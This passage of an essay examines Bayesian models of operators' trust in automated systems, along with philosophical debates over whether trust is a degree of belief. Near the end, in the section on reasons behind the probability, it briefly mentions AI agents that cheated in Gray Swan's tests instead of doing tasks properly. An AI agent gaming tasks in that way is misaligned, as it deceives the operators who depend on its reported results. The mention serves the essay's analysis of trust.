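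The model's accuracy also depended heavily on frequent new ratings. The error was 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the initial training from 10 trials to 40 reduced the error only from 0.072 to 0.068. Most people's ratings settled down after the early trials, so simply repeating a person's latest rating might have predicted the next few quite well. The researchers did not compare the model with this method, so it is hard to tell how much the model had learned about how people react to successes and failures.

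### Types of trust dynamics

Some participants' ratings were far from the model's predictions, and four participants almost always reported very low trust. Guo and Yang therefore sorted people into groups by two measures: the model's error for that person, and the average logarithm of their ratings, which is very low for anyone who often gives ratings near zero. They found three types:

- Bayesian decision makers, whose trust responded to performance and then stabilised, roughly as the model predicted.
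- Oscillators, whose trust fluctuated widely.
- Disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low.

The method cannot fully support these names. An oscillator might be a good Bayesian who thinks the drones' accuracy keeps changing, and a disbeliever might be one who started with a strong, low prior. But someone who rated their trust at 65% after every trial, whatever the drones did, would be easy to fit and would probably be classed as a Bayesian decision maker.

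*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* found the same three types among 130 people who did a similar task with a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. The table gives each type's average values. The starting trust comes from the average starting counts, which the researchers estimated from each person's whole series of ratings.

| Type | People | Starting trust | Success weight | Failure weight | Model's error |
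|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 64% | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 18% | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |

The Bayesian decision makers' starting counts added up to about 360 on average, so each trial had little effect. For a person with the group's average values, seeing 66 successes and 34 failures would raise trust from 64% to 66%. A few people with very large counts may have raised this average, but it suggests that many people in the group were classified as Bayesian decision makers because they hardly changed their ratings.

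Disbelievers gave lower ratings and also checked the pictures themselves more often, on 78% of trials compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. Checking took time away from steering, and the disbelievers' total scores were lower.

The researchers then tried to predict a person's type before that person had used the detector. They had asked participants about 28 personal characteristics, and seven differed significantly between the types: masculinity (here, belief in distinct gender roles), positive mood, extraversion, neuroticism, intellect, expecting technology to improve one's performance, and expecting automation to be nearly perfect. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on masculinity, positive mood, extraversion and intellect.

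A decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, used the seven characteristics to predict type with 70% accuracy. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 people were of that type. Unlike that guess, the tree identified 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators in the test group. Since its overall accuracy was still only 70%, it must have misclassified many Bayesian decision makers.

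The test group was a random fifth of the sample, so it probably contained only about three oscillators. The researchers had also used all 130 people, including the test group, to choose the seven characteristics. A new sample would be a much better test of whether the tree works.

### What a good fit shows

The disbelievers are the clearest evidence that the Beta model can fit people who don't follow Bayes' rule. On average, their failure weight was 15 times their success weight. With those weights, trust in a detector that was right 66% of the time would eventually settle at about 11%. Yet the model's error was almost as small for disbelievers as for Bayesian decision makers, because the weights could be fitted to their behavior.

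An operator who gives successes and failures unequal weights may still be reasoning well. For example, an operator who knows that they notice only about half of the alarm system's errors would be right to count each one they notice roughly twice. A failure weight of 2 fits this operator as well as one who overreacts, so an observer cannot distinguish them from the ratings alone.

An operator who weights every case equally may still be departing from Bayes' rule, because underweighting every case by the same amount looks the same as having a stronger prior.

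The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a broader criticism of this kind in 2011. They argued that the explanations in many Bayesian models of the mind come mostly from the hypotheses and priors rather than from Bayes' rule itself, and that researchers often choose those hypotheses and priors without measuring people's real environments or studying the mental processes involved. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared many Bayesian theories to just-so stories. A researcher who sees people depart from a model's predictions can change the prior, the likelihoods or the assumed penalties for error until the behaviour looks rational, and few researchers check whether a non-Bayesian model would fit as well.

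Defenders of Bayesian psychology, including Nick Chater and Thomas Griffiths, replied that the critics had misdescribed their view. They said that Bayes' rule is a framework for building models, much as calculus is in physics. Researchers can and do reject a model with particular priors when the data refute it, though no data can refute the framework itself. The defenders also said that few of them believe people reason perfectly or that the brain literally carries out the calculations. Their aim is to understand what problem people are solving and what a good solution would look like. Bowers and Davis answered that many published papers do seem to make these stronger claims, and that readers have taken them that way.

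The defenders are right that a particular model of trust can be refuted, and the Beta model failed for the oscillators. But the critics' warning applies when researchers estimate all four numbers from the same ratings they want to explain. This doesn't matter much if the aim is only to predict an operator's next rating, since a forecast can be useful without describing how the operator thinks. To show that people reason by Bayes' rule, researchers would have to fix more of the numbers in advance. For example, they could estimate a person's weights from their ratings of a system that is right 70% of the time, then test whether the same weights predict that person's ratings of a system that is right 90% of the time.

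### When the system's accuracy changes

Guo and Yang's model assumes that the system's ability stays constant, which they list as a limitation. Software updates regularly break this assumption. Suppose an operator has seen 200 verdicts from an alarm system that is right 90% of the time, and an update then reduces its accuracy to 60%. After another 20 verdicts, of which 12 are right, an operator who weights every verdict equally will still trust the system to be right 87% of the time.

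A common fix is to discount old cases. Before adding each new verdict, the operator multiplies both counts by a number slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the latest verdict counts as one case, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than ten, however long the record, so the operator in effect remembers only about ten cases. After the update, their trust would fall to about 64% within 20 verdicts.

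The drawback is that trust never settles. Once the memory is full, a single error will lower an operator's trust from 90% to 81%, even if the system has been right 90% of the time for years. The table compares three factors. The last column shows how far trust would typically be from the system's true accuracy after 1,000 verdicts, if that accuracy had stayed at 90%.

| Factor | Longest memory | Trust 20 verdicts after the update | Typical error if nothing changes |
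|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | Unlimited | 87% | 1 point |
| 0.99 | 100 cases | 84% | 2 points |
| 0.9 | 10 cases | 64% | 7 points |

Once the discounted total of past evidence stops growing, discounting is equivalent to prediction-error learning at a fixed rate. For a discount factor of 0.9, that rate is 10%. The right factor depends on how often systems of this kind change, and an operator who has used only one may have little idea how often that is.

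An operator with a short memory also loses evidence about rare conditions. If one alarm in ten happens during a storm, an operator whose memory holds ten alarms will remember only one storm alarm on average. They could keep separate counts for storms and dry weather, so that a long dry spell would not erase what they learned from the last storm.

When the vendor announces an update, the operator can reduce both counts once instead of discounting continuously. If updates arrive unannounced, the operator can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the system has changed. Suppose they know that the system used to be right 90% of the time, and think there is a 5% chance that a silent update has just lowered this to 60%. If four of the next ten verdicts are wrong, the likelihood ratio is about 22 to 1 in favour of the change. The operator should then be 54% sure of the change, and put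 the chance that the next verdict is right at about 74%. This method keeps trust steady until there is a reason to doubt the old record, but the operator has to guess in advance what kinds of change are likely.

Several fitted models allow for fading memory. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Akash and colleagues that keeps a running average of the person's past trust, in which older levels gradually lose influence. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) adds a "trust history dependency constant" to the usual starting counts and weights, and fits them all to the ratings a person gives after each task with a robot arm. Each added parameter can make a model more realistic, but it also makes a good fit easier to achieve and so less informative.

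### Models that do not use Bayes' rule for the operator

Other models can reproduce trust that rises with success and falls with failure. The best way to choose between them is to look for situations where their predictions differ.

Lee and Moray's time-series model, fitted to ratings from their simulated pasteurisation plant, makes trust a weighted sum of the previous trust, the plant's current and previous performance, and any current or previous fault, plus random noise. The effect of a fault fades over the following trials, but a fault of a given size causes the same immediate drop however long the operator has used the system. In the Beta model, an error that lowers trust by seven points for an operator with Beta(8, 2) would lower it by less than one point after another 100 cases with the same success rate. Guo and Yang think this difference is one reason their model predicted the drone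 ratings better.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, modelled the choice to use automation as well as trust in it. In their model, an operator switches between automatic and manual control only when their preference for automation (trust minus self-confidence) passes a threshold. The threshold was 0.27 in the fitted version, so operators using the automation would keep it on until their trust was 0.27 below their self-confidence, and those working manually would not turn it on until their trust was 0.27 above. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could therefore be using different modes, depending on which mode each had been using before. A rule of relying on whichever is more accurate, the operator or the automation, doesn't allow this.

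The threshold helped the model match data from 24 people running another simulated pasteurisation plant, who usually spent a whole trial in either automatic or manual mode. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much they used the automation, but with a threshold of zero this fell to 6% in one condition. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's six settings by searching for values that fitted well. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test of a theory, because it does not show how flexible the theory is.

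Their model also predicts, unusually, that if operators can judge the automation only while using it, as with a photocopier's automatic sorter, their belief in it drifts slowly back to where it started after they stop. An operator who started out optimistic would regain some lost confidence without seeing the automation succeed. Under Bayes' rule, the belief should stay where it was when use stopped, unless the operator has reason to think that someone has fixed the machine.

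Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few hidden states and moves between them with certain probabilities. They chose three states and labelled them low, medium and high trust. Their 245 participants judged whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. The model was better than several others at predicting whether participants would accept the advice. The others included a cost-benefit model in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its record, giving less weight to older results.

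Li and colleagues' model contains no measure of emotion, though they describe trust as an emotion and present the model as an alternative to treating reliance as a calculation. A hidden state in the model could equally represent a rough belief about the AI's accuracy. The cost-benefit model also used less information than theirs, since it ignored the details of each case and the participant's background.

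The states may not represent trust. The researchers labelled them by how often people in each state accepted the AI's advice. People in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay in it after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice, as one would expect. But people in the low state were also more likely to stay in it after accepting right advice, by 19 points. Good advice should not keep trust low, so the low state may partly reflect something else, such as a habit of alternating between the AI's answers and one's own.

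Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, draw on magnetic hysteresis, in which a piece of iron stays partly magnetised after the magnetic field weakens, so its state depends on its history as well as on the present field. They propose that trust similarly resists change, and resists it more the longer it has stayed at one level. A few disappointments may not affect long-established trust, but if they continue, trust falls along a steep curve and recovers along a gentler one. They present no data for the proposal. Evidence that early errors damage trust more than late ones is consistent with it, but the Beta model predicts the same thing.

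*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, October 2025) presents a model with separate responses to good and bad performance. Fifty-one people supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors, and reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The model measures performance as the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate so far. Robots that find survivors at a steady rate therefore count as performing well, however low that rate is. In the Beta model, by contrast, a steady but poor record leads to low trust.

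Williams and colleagues fitted the model to one session and tested it on the next. They sorted participants into clusters they called ambivalent (59%), pessimistic (33%) and optimistic (8%). For the pessimistic and optimistic clusters, a model of the whole cluster had a smaller maximum error than models fitted to individuals. They attribute this to overfitting, because the individual models could have captured quirks of the first session that did not recur. That is plausible, but the largest error among a few people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, so the comparison probably makes the cluster models look better than they are. The pessimistic cluster also had negative weights on performance, which would mean that finding survivors faster directly reduced these people's trust. That is hard to believe, even if the model fits quite well.

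An experiment could distinguish many of these models by varying when a system starts to fail. Suppose an alarm system is right 80% of the time, then starts getting every verdict wrong, after 20 verdicts for one group and after 100 for another. The models make different predictions about how the two groups' trust would compare.

| Model | What should happen if the failures start later |
|---|---|
| Guo and Yang's Beta model | Trust falls more slowly |
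| Lee and Moray's time series | Trust falls equally fast |
| Gao and Lee's decision model | Trust falls equally fast, and operators stop using the system only after it has fallen well below their self-confidence |
| Li and colleagues' hidden Markov model | Each person's trust drops in one or two jumps, and time already spent at high trust makes no difference |
| Unrein and colleagues' hysteresis model | Trust takes longer to start falling, then falls steeply |
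| Williams and colleagues' model for the whole population | Trust falls faster after the first few failures, because the average it uses for comparison stays high for longer |

Researchers would have to look at each person's ratings separately to tell whether trust fell gradually, as in the Beta model, or suddenly. If people's trust dropped suddenly but at different times, the group average would still fall smoothly.

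## Whether trust is a degree of belief

Suppose two operators of the same alarm system both think it is 95% reliable. One investigates every verdict, while the other stopped questioning them months ago and just acts on them. Many people would say that only the second operator trusts the system. If they are right, trust must be more than a belief about reliability, because both operators have that belief.

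The example supports its conclusion only if both operators face the same penalties and have the same evidence and prior strength. At the same level of trust, an operator with more to lose from a wrong verdict has more reason to check, and one with a weaker prior has more to learn from checking.

If trust is just a belief, two operators who hold the same belief about a system's reliability trust it equally, and if one checks it more than the other, one of them is checking too much or too little. This view is coherent, but it doesn't fit how people use the word "trust". Keren's *Trust and Belief* describes a shop owner who turns on a security camera before leaving an employee alone with the till. Keren argues that an owner who does this as a precaution against theft doesn't really trust the employee, even while believing the employee to be trustworthy.

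Keren nevertheless defends a belief-based account, in which trusting people requires believing that they are trustworthy and seeing this as a reason not to take precautions against them. The case of the two operators is a problem only for the stronger claim that trust is only a belief.

### The case for the belief view

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that trusting people means judging that they will be trustworthy. People can choose whether to act on this judgement, but not whether to hold it. Suppose a manager offers a bonus to every operator who trusts the new alarm system. The operators can stop checking its verdicts, but the bonus gives them no reason to think the verdicts are right, so it can't make them trust the system.

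Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, develops this kind of argument:

- People cannot trust someone merely because trusting would be useful or important.
- They cannot believe something merely because believing it would be useful, either. They need reasons that they think bear on whether it is true.
- If trust is a kind of belief, this explains why usefulness cannot produce it.

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks people can decide to trust without believing. His example is a drama-class exercise in which a person falls backwards for the others to catch. Hieronymi replies that someone who falls despite having doubts entrusts themselves to the group but doesn't fully trust it. In another of her examples, two friends arrange to meet for dinner, and one hears about a party that might tempt the other away. The first friend goes to the restaurant despite this doubt, and the other turns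 up too. The friend who was doubted can still complain, which suggests that trust depends on people's confidence as well as their actions.

Hieronymi doesn't think trust is an estimate of reliability. Someone who believes a friend only because the friend's record makes a lie improbable treats the friend "like a good thermometer". Trusting the friend involves relying on their goodwill, and on the fact that being counted on gives them a reason to come through. Hardin's account similarly depends on the trusted person having an interest in taking the truster's interests seriously.

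An alarm system has neither goodwill nor interests, so an operator can't trust it in either of these senses. But the point about the bonus still applies. An operator's confidence in the system should change only for reasons that bear on whether its verdicts are right.

### Betrayal and disappointment

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Suppose someone walks past your door at five to twelve every day, and you use this as a signal to leave for class. If they don't come one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint against them. If they had promised to knock and forgot, you could feel betrayed. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, uses this example to explain Baier's distinction. The argument is:

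1. People who trust someone risk betrayal.
2. People who merely expect something, however confidently, risk only disappointment.
3. Trust is therefore more than a confident expectation.

The conclusion leaves open whether trust is a belief. Baier thought that trust involves counting on another person's goodwill, and Keren lists her among the early philosophers who assumed that trust is a belief. If her argument works, that belief must be about more than reliability.

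Hieronymi also argues that the degree of betrayal depends on how strongly you believed the other person was trustworthy. Suppose you tell a friend a secret and the friend repeats it. If you had no doubt that the friend would keep it, the friend has betrayed both the secret and your confidence in them. If you had doubts and took the risk anyway, the friend has betrayed less trust because you trusted them less.

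Baier thought people could rely on objects but not trust them. Everett and colleagues cite other philosophers who call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" for similar reasons. If they are right, the Bayesian account would need a different name, but its mathematics would stay the same, because operators would still have beliefs about the system's reliability and Bayes' rule would still determine how much those beliefs should change.

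The philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests that people who feel betrayed by a product are blaming its makers. This fits the case of a vendor who hid a failed storm test. But as Nguyen points out, a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, and hardly at all about the manufacturer's intentions. People also speak of being betrayed by their own memory, or by the ground in an earthquake.

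Nguyen attributes such feelings to how closely a thing has become part of the way a person acts. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but a car's steering failure can feel like a betrayal. An operator who has acted on an alarm system's verdicts for years might likewise feel betrayed by a serious error. The operator may be right to feel that way, but how bad a failure would feel is not evidence of how likely it is, so it should not change the operator's estimate of how likely the next verdict is to be right.

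### Could resistance to evidence be a firm prior?

People who trust a friend with money for charity tend to disbelieve an accusation that the friend stole it. According to the philosopher Judith Baker, they do not reach this view by weighing the evidence for the friend's honesty against the accusation. The argument against treating trust as a belief is that a belief should respond to such evidence, while trust shapes how people interpret it and so resists it. Karen Jones concludes that trust is an attitude of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and that it works like an emotion, directing attention to some facts and away from others. Baker does not reject the view that trust is a belief but, as Keren notes, suggests reconsidering what makes a belief rational.

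A Bayesian can explain much of trust's resistance to contrary evidence as a firm prior. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a friend is honest, and someone accuses the friend of theft. If that accusation is 20 times as probable when the friend is a thief as when the friend is honest, the odds of honesty fall from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1, so you should still be 98% sure. You would be right to disbelieve the accusation, though an observer might think you had ignored it.

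A firm prior doesn't explain your response if you really did ignore the accusation, because even evidence that counts for little at first adds up. Three independent accusations of this strength should reduce your confidence from 99.9% to about 11%, but someone who dismisses and forgets each one will still be 99.9% sure after the third.

A firm prior also should not grow stronger on evidence that doesn't show whether the system was right. Suppose an operator with a Beta(9, 1) prior sees ten verdicts and cannot tell whether any of them was right. Trust should stay at 90%. An operator who counts all ten as successes because the system is usually right will end with Beta(19, 1) and trust of 95%, an increase based only on the prior.

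A firm prior also doesn't explain why examining the grounds for trust can weaken it, a feature of trust that Keren discusses. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. If an operator's prior comes from 950 correct verdicts out of 1,000, rereading that record should not change the prior.

Keren argues that trusting someone means seeing a reason not to take precautions, and that weighing further evidence is one of the main precautions people can take. For example, parents who hear their child crying may tell each other that they can trust the babysitter and go back to watching the show. Keren thinks this counts against Jones's view, because fear doesn't work the same way. People who are afraid of a harmless dog may overlook their many safe encounters with it, but once reminded, they don't treat their fear as a reason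 to dismiss those encounters.

A Bayesian has to explain why anyone should ever decline to look at evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who follow Bayes' rule never expect to make worse decisions by looking at free evidence first, so looking must have some drawback. With people, the drawback may be lost goodwill, since a babysitter whose employers keep checking may become less willing to make an effort for them. Checking an alarm system only takes the operator's time and attention. Resisting evidence may be part of being a good friend, but an operator owes the system no loyalty, so resisting evidence about it is usually a mistake.

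There may still be some trust that no one could derive from evidence. Coliva (2025) draws on Wittgenstein in *Hinge trust* to describe a basic trust that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, and that people can have in their senses and surroundings as well as in other people. An operator who checks a verdict against the door log assumes they are reading the log correctly. They could check that too, but only by relying on something else. Calling this trust a firm prior is misleading, because a person needs some of it before they have any evidence to update on.

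### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen gives a real case much like that of the two operators. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen lost trust in other drivers. Nguyen still had the same opinion of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but could no longer drive without worrying about them. If neither the belief nor the reliance changed, the lost trust must have been something else.

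Nguyen describes trusting something to do its job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will work with a disposition to deflect questions about whether it will. It comes in degrees, and strong enough reasons can overcome it. A person with this attitude isn't weighing evidence at all, so they aren't giving contrary evidence too little weight.

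A defender of the belief view could reply that Nguyen's belief did change. People may sincerely report the same estimate as before while some less conscious expectation of danger has risen, and that expectation could cause the worry. Bets might help settle the question. If people in this position would accept the same odds on a crash as before, it would be hard to maintain that their belief had changed.

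Beginning climbers raise the same question, because they often know that modern ropes don't break in normal use but still can't stop worrying about them. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them jump off repeatedly until they are bored. Even a climber who started with a flat prior on the rope's reliability would be 99.0% sure that it would catch the next fall after 100 successful catches, and 99.5% sure after 200. The second hundred jumps barely change that belief, but they may turn a nervous climber into one who thinks only about the climb.

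Nguyen does not claim that this is the only kind of trust, and accepts that trust in people often involves beliefs about their goodwill. But Nguyen designed the account to cover objects, so unlike Baier's, it applies fully to machines. The account is the most serious objection to equating an operator's trust with a probability.

Bayes' rule is still relevant even if trust is an unquestioning attitude. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited. An operator who spent one minute reconsidering each of 200 alarms a day would use more than three hours. Deciding what to leave unquestioned is a choice about how to use attention, and it should depend partly on the probability of an error.

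### Reasons behind the probability

The cognitive scientists Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust consists of beliefs about the other party and its circumstances, such as whether it can do the task, whether it will, and whether conditions will allow it to succeed. In their account, the probability of success follows from these beliefs. Different beliefs can produce the same probability, so a theory that keeps only the probability omits differences that affect what people decide and what would increase their trust.

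Suppose the sensors at a warehouse give the alarm system a clear reading for 80% of alarms, and the system judges 99% of clear readings correctly. At an office, the sensors give a clear reading for 99% of alarms, but the system judges only 80% of those correctly. If the system is always wrong without a clear reading, it is right about 79% of the time at both sites. But the warehouse needs better sensors, and the office needs better software. A wrong verdict should also lead to different conclusions, because the chance that the reading was unclear is 96% at the warehouse and only about 5% at the office.

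Both of those percentages come from Bayes' rule. The example is a good argument against reducing trust to one number, but a Bayesian can assign a probability to each of the underlying beliefs. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, do this for competence and disposition, and update the beliefs by Bayes' rule. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of the beliefs about opportunity, ability and willingness. They assume these are independent, although they also observe that people who trust someone's abilities expect that person to cope better with obstacles.

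Reasons can also help people question a conclusion. *An Argumentation-Based Approach to Handling Trust in Distributed Decision Making* (Parsons, Sklar and colleagues, 2013) describes software that records the arguments for and against a decision, with a number for how much the user trusts each source. In its example, a commander is deciding whether to send a team into the mountains. Paid informants and a reconnaissance team both report many enemy fighters there. Unlike a bare probability of success, the recorded arguments let the commander see that the highly trusted reconnaissance team's report is enough to call off the mission, and that the informants' report alone would not be.

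Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a person might rely on someone in one case and not in another, even if the overall probability is the same. People may well do this, but if an operator cares only about the next verdict, and an error would be equally harmful whatever its cause, the cause gives them no reason to decide differently.

This account applies to machines more easily than Baier's does, since it does not require the trusted party to have a mind. The operator of an ordinary alarm system can ignore willingness and consider only the system's abilities and the conditions. With an AI agent, something like willingness may matter too. The agents that cheated in Gray Swan's tests may have been able to do some of the tasks properly, so an operator should consider what such an agent tends to do as well as what it can do.

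### Trust in a system and trust in an output

Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust*, define two senses of trust in an AI system, trust1 and trust2. People have trust1 if they have evidence that the system behaves as they expect, for example because its success rate in tests is close enough to the expected rate. To have trust2, they must also find that the system's output fits what they already believed.

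In their example, a classifier that has done well in tests labels two pictures as wolves, but one of them shows a Siberian husky. A person who knows little about dogs trusts the output in both senses. A dog trainer recognises the husky and so does not have trust2 in this output, but still has trust1 because one error hardly affects the test record.

Petrolo and colleagues link trust1 to frequentist statistics, which treats probability as a long-run frequency, and trust2 to Bayesian statistics, because the person's background acts as a prior. But a Bayesian would use the test record too. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies as wolves, so a wolf is 19 times as likely as a husky to get that label. If it labels a picture as a wolf, someone who had thought the two animals equally likely should be 95% sure that the picture shows a wolf. A trainer who had been 99.9% sure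 that it showed a husky should be only about 2% sure that it shows a wolf.

Requiring an output to fit a person's existing beliefs also makes it hard for the system to correct those beliefs. If the trainer had only a blurred picture and was 80% sure it showed a husky, then by Bayes' rule the same output should make them 83% sure it showed a wolf, because the system is reliable. Under the definition of trust2, however, the trainer might reject the output because it conflicts with their earlier belief.

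The two operators are alike under both definitions. They have seen the same tests, and every verdict may fit what they already believed. Yet one still checks the verdicts and the other does not, so neither definition captures the difference between them.

### Trust ratings are not probabilities

In many experiments, people rate how much they trust a system. Suppose two people think an aid is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and then both lower their estimate to 80%. One treats the rating scale as a probability and lowers their rating from 90 to 80. The other gives a rating of zero to an aid that does no better than a coin toss, and so goes from 80 to 60. Their beliefs changed by the same amount, but a researcher who read the ratings as probabilities would think the second person had reacted twice as strongly.

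In the larger study, the people whom Guo and Yang's method classed as disbelievers had an average estimated starting trust of 18%. If they had thought the detector was right only 18% of the time about whether there was a threat, they should have assumed the opposite of whatever it reported. Instead, they usually checked the pictures themselves. Their low ratings may have meant that they would not accept its reports without question, or simply that they disliked it.

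Questionnaires can make it harder to tell whether trust is a degree of belief because, according to Everett and colleagues, many ask both whether people trust an AI system and whether they think it is reliable. Ratings of an AI's ability do not correlate perfectly with ratings of trust. Careless answers alone could cause that, but there is also evidence that trust ratings cover more than ability. Some questionnaires separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient.

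Evidence about trust ratings may therefore not hold for beliefs. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, ratings fell further when people gave up a right answer on the aid's advice than when they ignored its bad advice. This is a bias if the ratings reflect only beliefs about the aid's accuracy. If they partly reflect resentment at having been misled, the beliefs might have followed Bayes' rule exactly. Similarly, Biswas and colleagues found that people's probability estimates changed about half as much as they should have, but this does not show that their willingness to stop asking questions also changes slowly.

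Researchers could learn more by measuring probability judgments, trust and checking separately. After each trial, they could ask people for the probability that the next output will be right and how much they trust the system, and let them check the output for a fixed penalty. If people who gave the same probability differed in their trust ratings, and those ratings predicted who would check, that would be good evidence that the ratings measure something like Nguyen's unquestioning attitude.

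### What Bayes' rule can govern on either view

Bayes' rule can't restore every kind of lost trust. Nguyen's estimate of other drivers didn't need correcting after the accident, so recalculating it would not have made driving less worrying. The rule also can't determine whether a friend deserves loyalty or whether a vendor's conduct was a betrayal.

But the two operators also have a belief about how reliable the alarm system is, and the rule applies to that belief whatever else their trust includes. Suppose each operator's belief is Beta(95, 5), which carries the weight of 100 cases, and an audit finds that three of ten randomly chosen verdicts were wrong. The operator who has stopped asking and the one who checks everything then have the same reason to lower their estimate from 95% to about 93%.

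That operator can learn from an audit without questioning every verdict. Nguyen describes a memory researcher who studies how fallible human memory is, including her own, but still acts on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. An operator could similarly accept each verdict and read an audit of the system once a month. If the audits lowered their estimate enough to make checking worthwhile, they should start checking again.
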